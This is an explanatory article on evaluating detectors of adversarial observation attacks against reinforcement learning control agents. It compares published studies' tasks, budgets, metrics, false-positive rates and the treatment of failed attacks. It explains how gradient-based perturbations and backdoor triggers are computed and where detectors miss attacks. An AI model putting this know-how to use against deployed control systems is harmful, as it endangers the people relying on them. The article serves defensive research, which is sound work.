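# How the detection of adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning control agents is evaluated

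## Control agents, attacks on them and detectors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, receiving numerical rewards for its actions and adjusting itself so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use it to train control agents, which are programs that steer a real or simulated system such as a robot, a vehicle or a video game character. In most modern agents a neural network chooses the actions, and a very small, deliberately computed change to the network's input can completely change its output. An attacker who can alter what an agent senses can therefore make it act badly without modifying the agent itself. A detector is a second program that monitors the agent's inputs or actions and raises an alarm when it finds signs of tampering.

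Researchers have published such detectors since at least 2017 and have often reported high success rates. These rates are hard to compare because studies seldom use the same attack, test agent or unit of counting.

### A walking robot as example

A common test case is the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk forward without falling over. The *state* is the complete description of the robot's world at one moment. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives, which consists of 17 numbers giving the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities. By default, it leaves out how far the robot has walked. The agent responds to each observation with an *action*, which in Walker2D is a torque between −1 and 1 for each of the six joints. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. OpenAI's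 *Part 1*, an introductory text on the subject, uses "policy" and "agent" almost interchangeably because the policy determines what the agent does.

Each time step is one round of observation and action, and lasts 0.008 seconds in this simulation. After each step the agent receives a *reward*: one point for being upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for large torques. An *episode* is one run of the task. It ends after 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds), or earlier if the torso sinks below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). The *return* is the sum of all rewards in the episode. A robot that walks at three metres per second for the full 1,000 steps gets a return just under 4,000, while one that falls after 200 steps at the same speed gets about 800.

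The walker's actions are continuous, meaning that each torque can take any value in its range. The same is true of the other walking and running robots that researchers simulate with MuJoCo, a physics engine. Other tasks have a few discrete actions. In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the agent reads eight numbers about a descending spacecraft and either fires one of three engines or does nothing (a continuous version with adjustable throttles also exists). Agents for old Atari video games receive screen images and choose among a handful of joystick moves. An attack that disturbs an observation affects the discrete lander only if it changes which action the agent chooses, whereas nearly every disturbance shifts the walker's torques a little, and any harm builds up over many steps.

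### Observation attacks

An *observation attack* is a small, deliberately computed change to the observations an agent receives, meant to worsen its behaviour. If someone tampers with the walker's joint sensors, for example, the agent may receive the wrong knee angle and apply torques that suit a posture the robot is not in. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) defines the limit on the attacker as a distance ε within which the false observation must lie from the true one. This ε is the *perturbation budget*. Most studies apply it to each number separately, so with ε = 0.1 the attacker may shift all 17 readings at once, each by up to 0.1.

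Interpreting an attack's budget requires knowing the sensor's scale. A budget of 0.1 is almost six degrees for a joint angle in radians, and a tenth of the full range for a pixel whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that a budget of only 0.001 cut an Atari agent's return by half or more in many cases. An 8-bit image cannot store a change that small because its brightness levels are about 0.004 apart.

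Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, a one-pass technique from image classification that has become the standard simple test attack. The attacker computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the network's output with respect to each input. It shows whether raising or lowering each number in the observation would make the agent's preferred action less likely. The attacker then moves every number by the full budget ε in the harmful direction. The false observation is x + ε · sign(∇J), where J is a loss that grows as the agent's output moves away from its preferred action. The method is named after the sign because it ignores the size of each slope.

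This attack does more damage than random noise of equal size because its effects on the inputs add up. If an output is a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights of equal size w, the attack shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction and changes the output by ε · w · d. With random signs, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical change is only ε · w · √d. The attack is therefore stronger by a factor of √d, which is about 4 for the walker's 17 readings and 168 for an Atari agent that receives four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Real networks behave roughly like weighted sums for very small input changes, which is probably one reason why budgets in Atari studies can be so small.

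The method is popular because it requires little computation. Huang and colleagues chose it for that reason, accepting that methods requiring more computation may succeed more often. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library for testing agents under attack, still includes it. The method needs some adaptation for the walker, because a policy that outputs torques does not pick one preferred action from a fixed set. Xiong and colleagues search within the budget for the false observation that moves the torques as far as possible from those the agent would otherwise have applied.

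The *attack ratio* is the share of time steps in an episode that the attacker disturbs. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, one of the early detection studies, define it as the probability of an attack at each step and set it to 0.5, so about half the steps are attacked. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "attack fraction" for much the same thing. Xiong and colleagues do not fix the ratio in advance. Their attacker strikes only when the agent's own estimate of its future reward falls below a set value, for instance when the robot is already close to falling, so the ratio depends on how often that happens. The ratio does not specify when the attacks occur. In an episode of 1,000 steps, 500 attacked steps may be scattered at random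 or form one unbroken block.

### Scores, thresholds and signals

Nearly all detectors compute a *detector score* for a time step or a whole episode and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a *threshold*. A higher score means a more suspicious case. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test framework for anomaly detectors, requires every detector it tests to learn from normal runs and then return one score for each step of a new run.

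Researchers usually set the threshold using *calibration data*, which are attack-free runs kept apart from the test runs. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) describes a typical procedure. The detector learns normal behaviour from one set of clean episodes and scores another set, and a chosen percentile of those scores becomes the threshold. With 20 clean walker episodes of 1,000 steps and one score per step, the 99th percentile leaves 200 of the 20,000 scores above the threshold. If new clean runs resemble the old ones, about one step in a hundred will raise a false alarm, or ten per episode. For one of their detectors, Mittag and colleagues instead use the highest score in the held-out clean data. This makes false alarms rare, but a single outlier can raise the threshold so high that the detector misses real attacks.

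The scores draw on several kinds of signal:

- **Prediction.** A model forecasts the next observation from earlier ones, and the score is the gap between the forecast and what the agent received, a principle that *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) calls "anomaly detection by prediction failure".
- **Reconstruction.** A network learns to compress normal observations and restore them, and the score is the error it makes in restoring a new one. Xiong and colleagues raise the alarm when the worst-restored reading is off by more than the threshold.
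- **Action probabilities.** Lin and colleagues feed the agent both the received game image and a predicted one, and compare the probabilities it gives to each action in the two cases.
- **Action sequence.** The detector in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* does not analyse the image at all. It compares the pattern of actions in the current game with the pattern in clean games.

Some detection signals are available only for certain agents. A policy that outputs one fixed set of torques per observation has no action probabilities to compare. A detector that relies on these probabilities in Atari games would therefore need a substitute, such as the distance between two sets of torques, to run on the walker.

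### Four outcomes and three rates

For each case, whether a single step or a whole episode, an attack is either present or absent and the detector either raises an alarm or does not. Suppose an attacker disturbs 100 of the walker's 1,000 steps, and a made-up detector gives a verdict on each step:

| | Attacked steps (100) | Clean steps (900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 90 true positives | 45 false positives |
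| **No alarm** | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of attacked cases that raise an alarm (90 of 100, or 90%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of attack-free cases that raise one (45 of 900, or 5%). Each of these rates uses one column of the table. *Precision* uses the top row and is the share of alarms caused by real attacks (90 of 135, or 67%). One alarm in three is therefore false, although the detector raises an alarm on only one clean step in twenty. Precision also depends on the attack ratio. If the attacker disturbs 500 of the 1,000 steps and the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, it raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, and its precision rises to 95%.

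For one agent, a hopping robot under attack, Xiong and colleagues report that the detector missed almost no attacked observations and had an F1 score (a kind of average of recall and precision) of 0.82. With recall at essentially 1, that F1 score implies a precision of about 0.7, so roughly three in ten alarms were false. Raising the threshold would remove some of these false alarms but eventually let attacks through. Metrics such as the AUROC are meant to summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds. All of these measures also depend on which cases count as attacks, since some studies leave out failed attacks, meaning those that did not have the effect the attacker wanted.

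### Robustness, faults and unfamiliar conditions

Detection is different from robustness, which *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes as an agent's ability to keep performing well when its surroundings change or an attacker interferes. The natural measure of robustness is the return, and *RoAd-RL* reports how far it drops under attack. Detectors are evaluated with the outcome table instead. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, puts detection in a separate category from the training methods that harden the policy.

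A detector's accuracy does not by itself determine how well the agent performs under attack. Xiong and colleagues pair their detector with a denoiser, a network that replaces suspicious observations with an estimate of the true ones. With this defence switched on and no attack, one of their walkers reached an average return of 4,712. Under attack with a budget of 0.1, the return was 751 without the defence and 4,005 with it, about 85% of the clean figure. The recovery depended on both the detector and the denoiser. A perfect detector whose alarms led to no countermeasure would have left the return at 751, while a hardened policy might have kept walking without any alarm. False alarms do little harm in this design, because the denoiser only replaces a true reading with a close estimate of it. They would do far more harm in a car that pulls over at every alarm.

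A detector may also raise an alarm when there is no attack. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, sort disturbances by what they alter. Sensory anomalies change the observation but not the world, as when dust on a camera lens distorts one image after another. Semantic anomalies change how the world responds to the agent's actions, as when gravity or, in an example from *DEEDEE* (2025), wind differs from the training environment. For the walker, a worn joint sensor that reads three degrees too high is a *fault*. A slippery floor is an *unfamiliar condition*, because the readings are correct but the agent has never trained on such a surface. An attack enters through the sensors, as the fault does, but someone has computed it against this particular policy.

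A detector trained only on clean runs cannot be expected to tell these causes apart, so whether its alarm counts as correct depends on the study. If the joint sensor wears out, an alarm is correct in a study of anomalies and false in a study of attacks. Good results on one kind of disturbance also do not carry over reliably to another. Nasvytis and colleagues found that leading detectors could not identify noise that persisted from one step to the next, a pattern that earlier benchmarks had neglected. Several methods tested by Mittag and colleagues detected disturbed observations with high accuracy, but delayed observations remained difficult. The disturbances in that study represent malfunctions and changed surroundings and were not optimised against the agent, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector would catch a computed attack.

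## How published detection studies differ

Researchers have no common protocol for testing attack detectors on control agents. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the robustness benchmarks and metrics available at the time. Six years later, *RoAd-RL* still describes the field as "highly fragmented". Most groups write their own test code and choose different attack settings, perturbation budgets, metrics and ways of reporting results.

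Lin and colleagues published an early detector in 2017. Among later studies, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, 2023) look for attacks on Atari agents in the curvature of the policy's loss function around each observation. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (*Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*) protect a simulated car, and Majadas, García and Fernández (*Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, 2024) use four small textbook tasks. Guo and Huang (*PolicyGuard*, 2026) search for backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that an attacker builds into an agent and later triggers with, for example, a small patch of pixels. The RoAd-RL library includes a detector that replaces suspicious observations with the most recent clean one.

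In the agent column below, DQN, DDQN, A2C, PPO, TD3, SAC and Dyna-Q are training algorithms.

| Study | Task | Agent | Attack | Positive case | Unit of decision | Metric | False-positive rate | Earlier detectors compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Five Atari games | DQN | Fast gradient sign and two iterative methods, ε = 0.003 | Attacked step on which the action changed | Step | Precision–recall curve | Not stated | Three for image classifiers |
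| *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* | Three Atari games | DQN, A2C, PPO | Fast gradient sign and four reusable perturbations, ε = 0.01 | Attacked episode | Episode | Precision, recall | Not stated | Lin and colleagues' detector, by return and games lost |
| Xiong and colleagues | Five MuJoCo robots | TD3, PPO | Four, including a trained attacker, ε = 0.075 to 0.15 | Attacked observation | Step | F1, false-negative rate | At most 5%, in attack-free runs | None |
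| Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen | Seven Atari games | DDQN | Six, including fast gradient sign | Attacked observation | Step | True-positive rate | 1% | One for image classifiers |
| Pintor and colleagues | Highway driving | PPO | Three forced manoeuvres | Step from an attacked episode | Step (one per episode) | AUROC, crash rate | 10%, in the crash test | None |
| Majadas and colleagues | Grid world, mountain car, cart-pole, acrobot | Dyna-Q, DQN | Four strategies for shifting the readings | Altered transition | Step | "Accuracy", AUROC | Not stated | None |
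| Guo and Huang | Three Atari and four two-player games | Networks with a backdoor | Backdoor triggers | Step with an active backdoor | Step | AUROC | About 10%, in one test | Six for backdoors |
| *RoAd-RL* | Lunar lander, highway driving | DQN, PPO, SAC | Fast gradient sign and two iterative methods | Not stated | Step | Return, risk and safety measures | Not stated | None |

### Shared names, different tests

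Only seven of the 28 possible pairs among the eight studies share a task. Four studies include the Atari game Pong, which accounts for six of these pairs. Pintor and colleagues use the same highway simulator as RoAd-RL, which accounts for the seventh.

Only one pair of studies also matches in agent, attack and metric. Lin and colleagues and *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* both attack DQN agents in Pong with the fast gradient sign method and report precision and recall, but their tests differ. Lin and colleagues use a budget of 0.003, attack about half the steps and classify each step separately. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* uses a budget of 0.01, attacks throughout the episode and classifies each episode as a whole. A precision of 0.9 would mean that a tenth of the flagged steps were clean in the first study, but a tenth of the flagged episodes in the second. No two studies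 therefore have directly comparable detection rates.

Studies can also use the same name for different attacks. Majadas and colleagues credit their "uniform" attack, which applies a perturbation at every step, to Huang and colleagues, whose attacker computes each perturbation from the policy's gradient. The attacker in Majadas and colleagues' version instead picks at random from six predefined shifts.

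Only four of the studies report a false-positive rate, and the rates range from 1% to 10%. Almost any detector catches more attacks when it is allowed ten times as many false alarms, so true-positive rates measured at 1% and at 10% are not comparable.

### Conditions behind two sets of high scores

Pintor and colleagues train an agent to drive on a simulated highway. The agent reads the positions and velocities of nearby vehicles and, at each of up to 40 steps, changes lane to the left or right, speeds up, slows down or carries on. The attacker alters these readings to force a particular action. Separate attacks make the car brake in its lane, accelerate constantly, or switch lanes back and forth.

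Pintor and colleagues trained eleven general-purpose anomaly detectors on the policy network's activations, the intermediate values that the network computes when choosing an action. They trained the detectors on activations from 500 clean steps and tested them on 1,000 other clean steps and 1,000 steps from each of three attacks. Eight of the eleven reached an AUROC of 1.00 on all three attacks, and the weakest reached 0.90.

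These scores come from the largest budget in the study, 3.0. This budget limits the combined size of all the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares), whereas most other studies limit each change separately. If the readings run from 0 to 1, as the study's attack formula requires, a budget of 3.0 lets the attacker move nine readings from one end of their range to the other. Changes that large should be far easier to detect than subtle ones, and the published AUROC table leaves out the five smaller budgets.

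Pintor and colleagues also measured crashes. They set one detector's threshold so that 10% of clean steps raise an alarm, and assumed that the car stops safely in the emergency lane at the first alarm. They report that the detector prevents the crashes that the attacks would have caused. However, a car that often stops for false alarms would also avoid crashes. If false alarms were independent from step to step, the chance of at least one in a clean 40-step drive would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower. The study does not report how often clean drives are stopped, because its crash curves include clean driving only without the detector. The AUROC results do not show this either, since they use a single random step from each episode.

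Majadas and colleagues tested their detector on a ten-by-ten grid and three classic control problems: driving a weak car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part arm. The detector judges *transitions*, each made up of an observation, the action that followed, the next observation and the reward, because a false observation can look normal by itself even when it could not have followed the previous one. In a small maze, for example, a detector that checks only the reported cell would miss an attacker who reports a cell that the agent often visits but could not have reached in one move.

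The detector tested by Majadas and colleagues sorts about 25,000 clean transitions into as many as 1,024 clusters. It raises an alarm when a new transition lies farther from the nearest cluster centre than that cluster's radius. They report an "accuracy" from 0.61 to 1.00, with the lowest value for the uniform attack on the car in the valley. This "accuracy" appears to be the share of attacks that the detector catches, and they give no false-positive rate for the same threshold.

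The definition of the radius suggests that this rate is high. For a cluster with centre c and n clean transitions τ₁ to τₙ, the radius is their average distance from the centre:

β = (1/n) · Σ d(τⱼ, c)

In many distributions, roughly half the values lie above the average. Unless the members of a cluster are almost identical, as they are in the grid world, the detector will flag a large share of the clean transitions it learned from. Flagging half of all transitions at random would score 0.50 on this measure, so 0.61 looks weak.

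The results for the two-part arm suggest the same thing. The detector catches every strategically timed attack on this task, a type of attack made only when the agent strongly prefers one action over another. Yet Majadas and colleagues report a comparatively poor AUROC for the same attack and task. They also observe that clean transitions in this task lie unusually far from the cluster centres. One would expect a perfect catch rate with a poor AUROC if the threshold were so low that it also produced many false alarms.

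Some of the study's false positives are debatable, because an operator might well want those alarms. One of the attacks steers the agent into unfamiliar states and then stops. The detector keeps raising alarms while the agent remains in those states, and the study counts them as false because the attacker is no longer altering the readings.

### Few tests against earlier detectors

Lin and colleagues published a detector six years before Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen described theirs as the "first method to investigate detection of adversarial manipulations in deep reinforcement learning". Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's narrower claim to be the first to detect attacks from the shape of the policy's loss function may well be true.

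Their reference list includes a 2017 paper by Lin, but that paper is about when to attack an agent, not how to detect attacks. Xiong and colleagues and Majadas and colleagues also cite the attack paper and not the detection paper. Pintor and colleagues cite the detector by Lin and colleagues but set it aside because, they say, it and similar methods need an environment whose full state the agent knows. This reason is doubtful, because the detector predicts the next game image from earlier images and actions and does not require the full state.

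Only *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* tests the 2017 detector. It rebuilds the detector and tunes the threshold for the best detection and recovery, but reports the agent's returns and the share of games it lost instead of a detection rate. In Pong, with a perturbation budget of 0.01, the rebuilt defence restored a perfect score under the fast gradient sign method, but the agent lost every game under two attacks that reuse one perturbation for many observations. The agent lost no games under those two attacks when it used AD³, the paper's own detector.

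The scoring rules favour AD³, because a game counted as not lost as soon as its detector raised an alarm, whereas an agent with the older defence had to play on and win. The older detector may also have raised alarms in the games its agent lost, and the AD³ rule would have counted those games as not lost.

Other studies compare their detectors with methods from image classification. Lin and colleagues use three, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen use one. These methods judge each image separately and ignore the order of events, which is often the most useful evidence in a control task. Outperforming them does not show how a detector ranks among those designed for agents. Xiong and colleagues compare the return achieved by their defence with that of a hardened policy, so their comparison does not rank detectors.

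Guo and Huang come closest to a proper comparison of detectors. They test their backdoor detector against earlier ones, two of which were designed for reinforcement learning, using the same games, attacks and metric. Their detector ranked second on one class of attacks.

### Percentages without their conditions

A survey of many defences has room for only a sentence or two on each, so it can easily omit the conditions under which a detection rate was measured. Suppose a survey reports an accuracy of 60% to 100% for the 2017 detector by Lin and colleagues. They give no accuracy figure themselves, but publish precision–recall curves for five games and three attacks, with each curve covering many thresholds. A reader could not tell whether the survey's range reflects differences between games, attacks or thresholds.

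Nor can a reader convert the curves exactly into accuracy. For precision p, recall r and a share π of positive cases, the formula is:

accuracy = 1 − π(1 − r) − πr(1 − p)/p

Lin and colleagues attack about half the steps but count an attacked step as positive only if the attack changed the agent's action. They do not report how often that happened, so the proportion of positive steps (π) is unknown.

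The lower end of such a range would also be hard to interpret without π. If half the cases are positive, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 50% of the time, so 60% is a small improvement. If only one case in ten is positive, the same detector is right 90% of the time, so 60% is worse.

Even a paper's own abstract can leave out conditions that apply to its results. According to the abstract of *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations*, AD³ detects "all known adversarial perturbations" against reinforcement learning agents, but the appendix lists a recall of 0.2 for one attack on an agent that plays the Atari game Breakout.

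### Which differences are justified

Some variety among studies is reasonable because tasks and threats differ. Game images and joint sensors need different limits on perturbation size, and some detectors work only with certain kinds of agent. A car needs an alarm within a few steps, whereas an engineer investigating a lost game can wait until it ends. Backdoors need separate tests because the attacker has tampered with the agent and not just with its sensors. If every study used the same game and the same attack, the resulting detectors would probably work only in that setting.

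The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm, so studies may reasonably choose different false-positive rates, but they should still report them. Researchers can count false alarms if they have set a threshold and have clean test runs. Whatever the task, a study can also state whether failed attacks count, what share of steps the attacker disturbs, and how the detection rate changes with the attack budget. A high score at one large budget is hard to interpret without the scores at smaller ones.

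The shortage of direct comparisons is hardest to excuse in Pong, where researchers had both a common game and a published detector to run on it. Rebuilding someone else's detector takes work, and a poor reconstruction can make it look worse than it is. But *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* had already rebuilt the detector, and could have reported its precision and recall next to those of its own detector.

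## Failed attacks and what counts as a positive case

Recall is the share of positive cases that a detector flags, so it depends on which cases a study counts as positive. An attacker can alter an observation without changing the agent's action, and a changed action can be harmless. Some studies count these failed attacks as positives and others leave them out. This choice can change recall by tens of percentage points even though the detector raises the same alarms.

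### Four labels for one step

Suppose an attacker tampers with the speed readings of the simulated lander. A time step can then carry up to four labels:

- **Perturbed.** The attacker altered the observation at this step.
- **Action-changing.** The agent chose a different action from the one it would have chosen on the true observation.
- **Harmful.** The new action lowered the return that the agent could expect from that point on.
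- **Ruined.** The step belongs to an episode that the attack spoiled, for instance by making the lander crash.

If the agent fires the main engine, as it would have without the false reading, the step is perturbed but the action is unchanged. If the false reading makes it fire a side engine high above the ground, the action changes, but the agent has time to correct the drift and loses almost nothing. The same mistake just before touchdown may cause a crash, which makes every step part of a ruined episode, including steps the attacker never touched.

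In Atari games too, labels based on perturbed inputs, changed actions or harm to the agent's play can differ. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, point out that Pong's six actions only move the paddle up, move it down or leave it in place. An attack that swaps one "up" action for the other therefore has no effect on the game. They also compared two ways of timing an attack with a budget of 0.001. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, did little damage, while about 120 perturbations were very effective when placed where the agent's own value estimate was high because it was close to scoring.

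An attack can also sharply reduce an agent's return without changing most of its actions. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, attacks on agents playing the road-crossing game Freeway changed as few as 20% to 30% of the actions in some episodes. This made the attacks harder to detect for AD³, which looks for unusual action sequences, and its scores were imperfect in three of 15 settings. One of the three was the fast gradient sign attack on a DQN agent, which nevertheless cut the agent's average return from 34 to 0.

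"Harmful" is the hardest label to apply, because nobody can observe expected return directly. Researchers can estimate it with a Q-function, Q(s, a), which gives the expected return after action a in state s. The loss from an attack is then Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′), where s is the true state, a is the agent's action on the true observation, and a′ is its action on the false one. The agent's value estimate for the false observation is a poor substitute, because a false reading can make a walking robot seem about to fall while barely changing its torques. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* uses this to explain why its attacks on walking robots, which work by lowering the value estimate, needed a budget of at least 0.2 to be effective.

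An attack can also cause harm without lowering the return. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether attacks cause safety violations, and includes an attack that steers agents towards higher predicted reward. If such an attack led to both a collision and a high return, a label based on return would mark the attack as failed.

Guo and Huang draw their validation steps in equal numbers from runs of a benign policy and runs of a backdoored one. They count every step from the backdoored policy as positive, even if the benign policy would have taken the same action.

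### The filter in the 2017 detector

Lin and colleagues use the action-changing label to define positive cases. At every step of an Atari game, their detector does the following:

1. A prediction network forecasts the current game image from the previous few images and the actions the agent took.
2. The agent's policy processes the image it actually received and gives a probability for each action.
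3. The same policy processes the forecast image and gives a second set of probabilities.
4. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

The score is D = Σ |π(a | forecast) − π(a | received)|, summed over all actions a. It ranges from 0, when the two action distributions are identical, to 2, when no action has a positive probability in both. The method assumes that the attacker computed the perturbation to fool the policy, not the prediction network. The forecast should then stay close to the true image even if earlier images were also perturbed.

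Lin and colleagues tested this on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game they trained three DQN agents and collected a million images for the prediction network while the agent took a random action 30% of the time. The attacker knew the policy but not the detector. They used the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, which repeats the first method in small steps, and an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner.

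Over five runs per game, the detector's precision–recall curves compared favourably with those of three detectors built for image classifiers. In a separate trial with attacks in blocks of 200 frames, the detector's score rose during the attacks and fell between them. In Pong, prediction networks with more training forecast the images more accurately, and the detector's average precision rose as the forecasts improved. After an alarm, the agent could also act on the forecast image, which kept its return good even when the attacker disturbed a large share of the steps.

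Lin and colleagues exclude unsuccessful attempts, warning that including them "may produce unreasonably high performance". They give no figures with the failures included, so readers cannot check this on their data.

Even the "perturbed" label is uncertain for these agents, because their input is the last four game images. If a perturbed image stays in the agent's memory, it remains in the input for the next three steps. At the study's attack ratio of 0.5, the input would then contain at least one perturbed older image in seven of every eight steps where the new image is clean (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875).

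### Whether failures inflate the results

Take 1,000 attacked steps, of which 300 change the agent's action and 700 do not, and 1,000 clean steps. A made-up detector flags 270 of the 300 successful attacks, 280 of the 700 failures and 10 of the clean steps. A study can treat the failures in three ways:

| The 700 failed attacks | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as positives | 550/1,000 = 0.55 | 550/560 = 0.98 | 10/1,000 = 1% |
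| Dropped | 270/300 = 0.90 | 270/280 = 0.96 | 10/1,000 = 1% |
| Count as negatives | 270/300 = 0.90 | 270/560 = 0.48 | 290/1,700 = 17% |

For recall, the warning is wrong in this example. Including the failures lowers it from 0.90 to 0.55, so the filter makes the detector look better. In general, if a share s of the attacks succeeds, and the detector catches a share R₁ of the successes and R₀ of the failures, then:

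recall over all attacks = s · R₁ + (1 − s) · R₀

Including failed attacks raises recall only if the detector catches them more often than successful ones. The difference between filtered and unfiltered recall is (1 − s)(R₁ − R₀), which here is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

The warning is correct for precision. When failed attacks count as positives, every alarm on one becomes a true positive, so precision cannot fall. A useless detector that flags every step has a precision of 0.50 if failures are positives, 0.23 if the study drops them and 0.15 if they are negatives. Counting failures as positives therefore raises the baseline of a precision–recall curve.

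Lin and colleagues state that only successful attacks count as positives, but they do not say whether failed attacks count as negatives or are excluded. In the example, precision is 0.48 if failed attacks count as negatives and 0.96 if they are excluded.

Published figures that separate the groups come from image classification. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes one of the detectors that Lin and colleagues used for comparison. It simplifies an image, for example by reducing the number of colours or smoothing it, and raises an alarm if the classifier's output changes too much. The study reports separate detection rates for successful attacks, failed attacks and clean images:

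| Images | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98% | 20% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 85% | 22% | 5% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 86% | 25% | 8% |

The detector flags failed attacks three to five times as often as clean images, but far less often than successful attacks. Counting failed attacks as positives would therefore lower recall, as in the made-up example, by an amount that depends on how many attacks fail. *Feature Squeezing* used a stricter threshold to compare its detector with a rival, MagNet. At that threshold, excluding failed attacks raised *Feature Squeezing*'s recall from 69% to 79% on MNIST, where about 15% of attacks had failed, but only from 61% to 62% on CIFAR-10, where fewer than 3% had. The share of failed attacks can be much larger on a control agent, as in the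 Freeway episodes with 70% to 80% unchanged actions, and it also varies with the agent under attack.

Detectors of this kind respond weakly to failed attacks because a failed attack need not change the agent's action probabilities much. If an agent gives its preferred action a probability of 0.80 and the runner-up 0.15, an attack can reverse their order only by shifting the two probabilities by a combined total of at least 0.65. With a perfect forecast, the score used by Lin and colleagues must then also be at least 0.65. A failed attack has no such minimum score. The filter therefore tends to keep high-scoring cases, but not always, because an agent that gives two actions nearly equal probabilities can switch after a tiny shift.

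A detector that inspects only the image has no such link to the agent's choice. Suppose it catches 75% of both successful and failed attacks. Over all attacks, its recall is 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the hypothetical detector above. After failed attacks are filtered out, its recall is still 0.75, but the other detector's rises to 0.90. Filtering can therefore change which detector ranks first. In the MNIST comparison, filtering raised recall by 10 points for feature squeezing but only 4 for MagNet, which uses a network that reconstructs images. MagNet was ahead both with and without filtering.

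The filter also complicates one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons. The dropout-based detector needed a different agent, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Attacks on that agent may fail at different steps, so the filter probably leaves this detector with a different set of positive cases.

### A detector that loses recall when failures drop out

Filtering does not always help a detector. For example, a detector might raise an alarm when the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, −Σ p ln p, exceeds 0.6. The entropy is low when one action dominates and high when several are about equally likely.

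| Situation | Action probabilities | Entropy | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | No |
| Failed attack | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Successful attack | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.20 | No |

The failed attack makes the agent less confident but does not change its action. The successful attack goes further and makes the agent confident in a wrong action, and the score is lower than on the clean step. If the detector flags 560 of 700 failed attacks and 60 of 300 successful ones, its recall is 0.62 over all attacks and 0.20 over successful ones. The warning by Lin and colleagues is correct for this detector, because a study that included failed attacks would hide how poorly it detects the attacks that matter.

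Strong attacks do sometimes look more normal than clean inputs, as the successful attacks do in the constructed case. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, measured the uncertainty of image classifiers under two iterative attacks. For three of their four models, the AUROC fell below 0.5 because the classifier was more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. They suggest flagging any image whose uncertainty is unusually high or low. They do not report detection rates for failed attacks, so their results do not test the other half of the constructed case.

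### Continuous actions

Counting an attack as successful if it changes the action works for Pong but not for the walker. Nearly every attack shifts the walker's torques a little, so filtering out failed attacks would remove almost none. A study therefore needs a threshold for how large the change must be.

One approach is to measure the distance between the agent's actions on the true and false observations. Xiong and colleagues use the straight-line distance for agents that always respond to an observation in the same way. For agents that add random variation to their torques, they scale the difference by that variation, so a shift of 0.1 is large if a torque normally varies by 0.05 and negligible if it varies by 0.5. They also cite a theorem showing that the distance between the agent's action distributions with and without the attack limits how far its expected return can fall. A small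 distance therefore guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the distance is large.

A cut-off then turns the distance into a label. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) uses a steering deviation of 0.3. In one illustrated example, an iterative attack visibly distorted the image but shifted the steering by only 0.07, so it counts as a failure. The study also shows how the success rate varies with the cut-off, which is useful because the choice of cut-off is partly arbitrary. If an attack's effects were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a cut-off of 0.05 would make 90% of the attacked steps positive, and a cut-off of 0.3 only 40%. Researchers should fix the cut-off before they see the detector's results, since they could otherwise pick the value that makes the detector look best.

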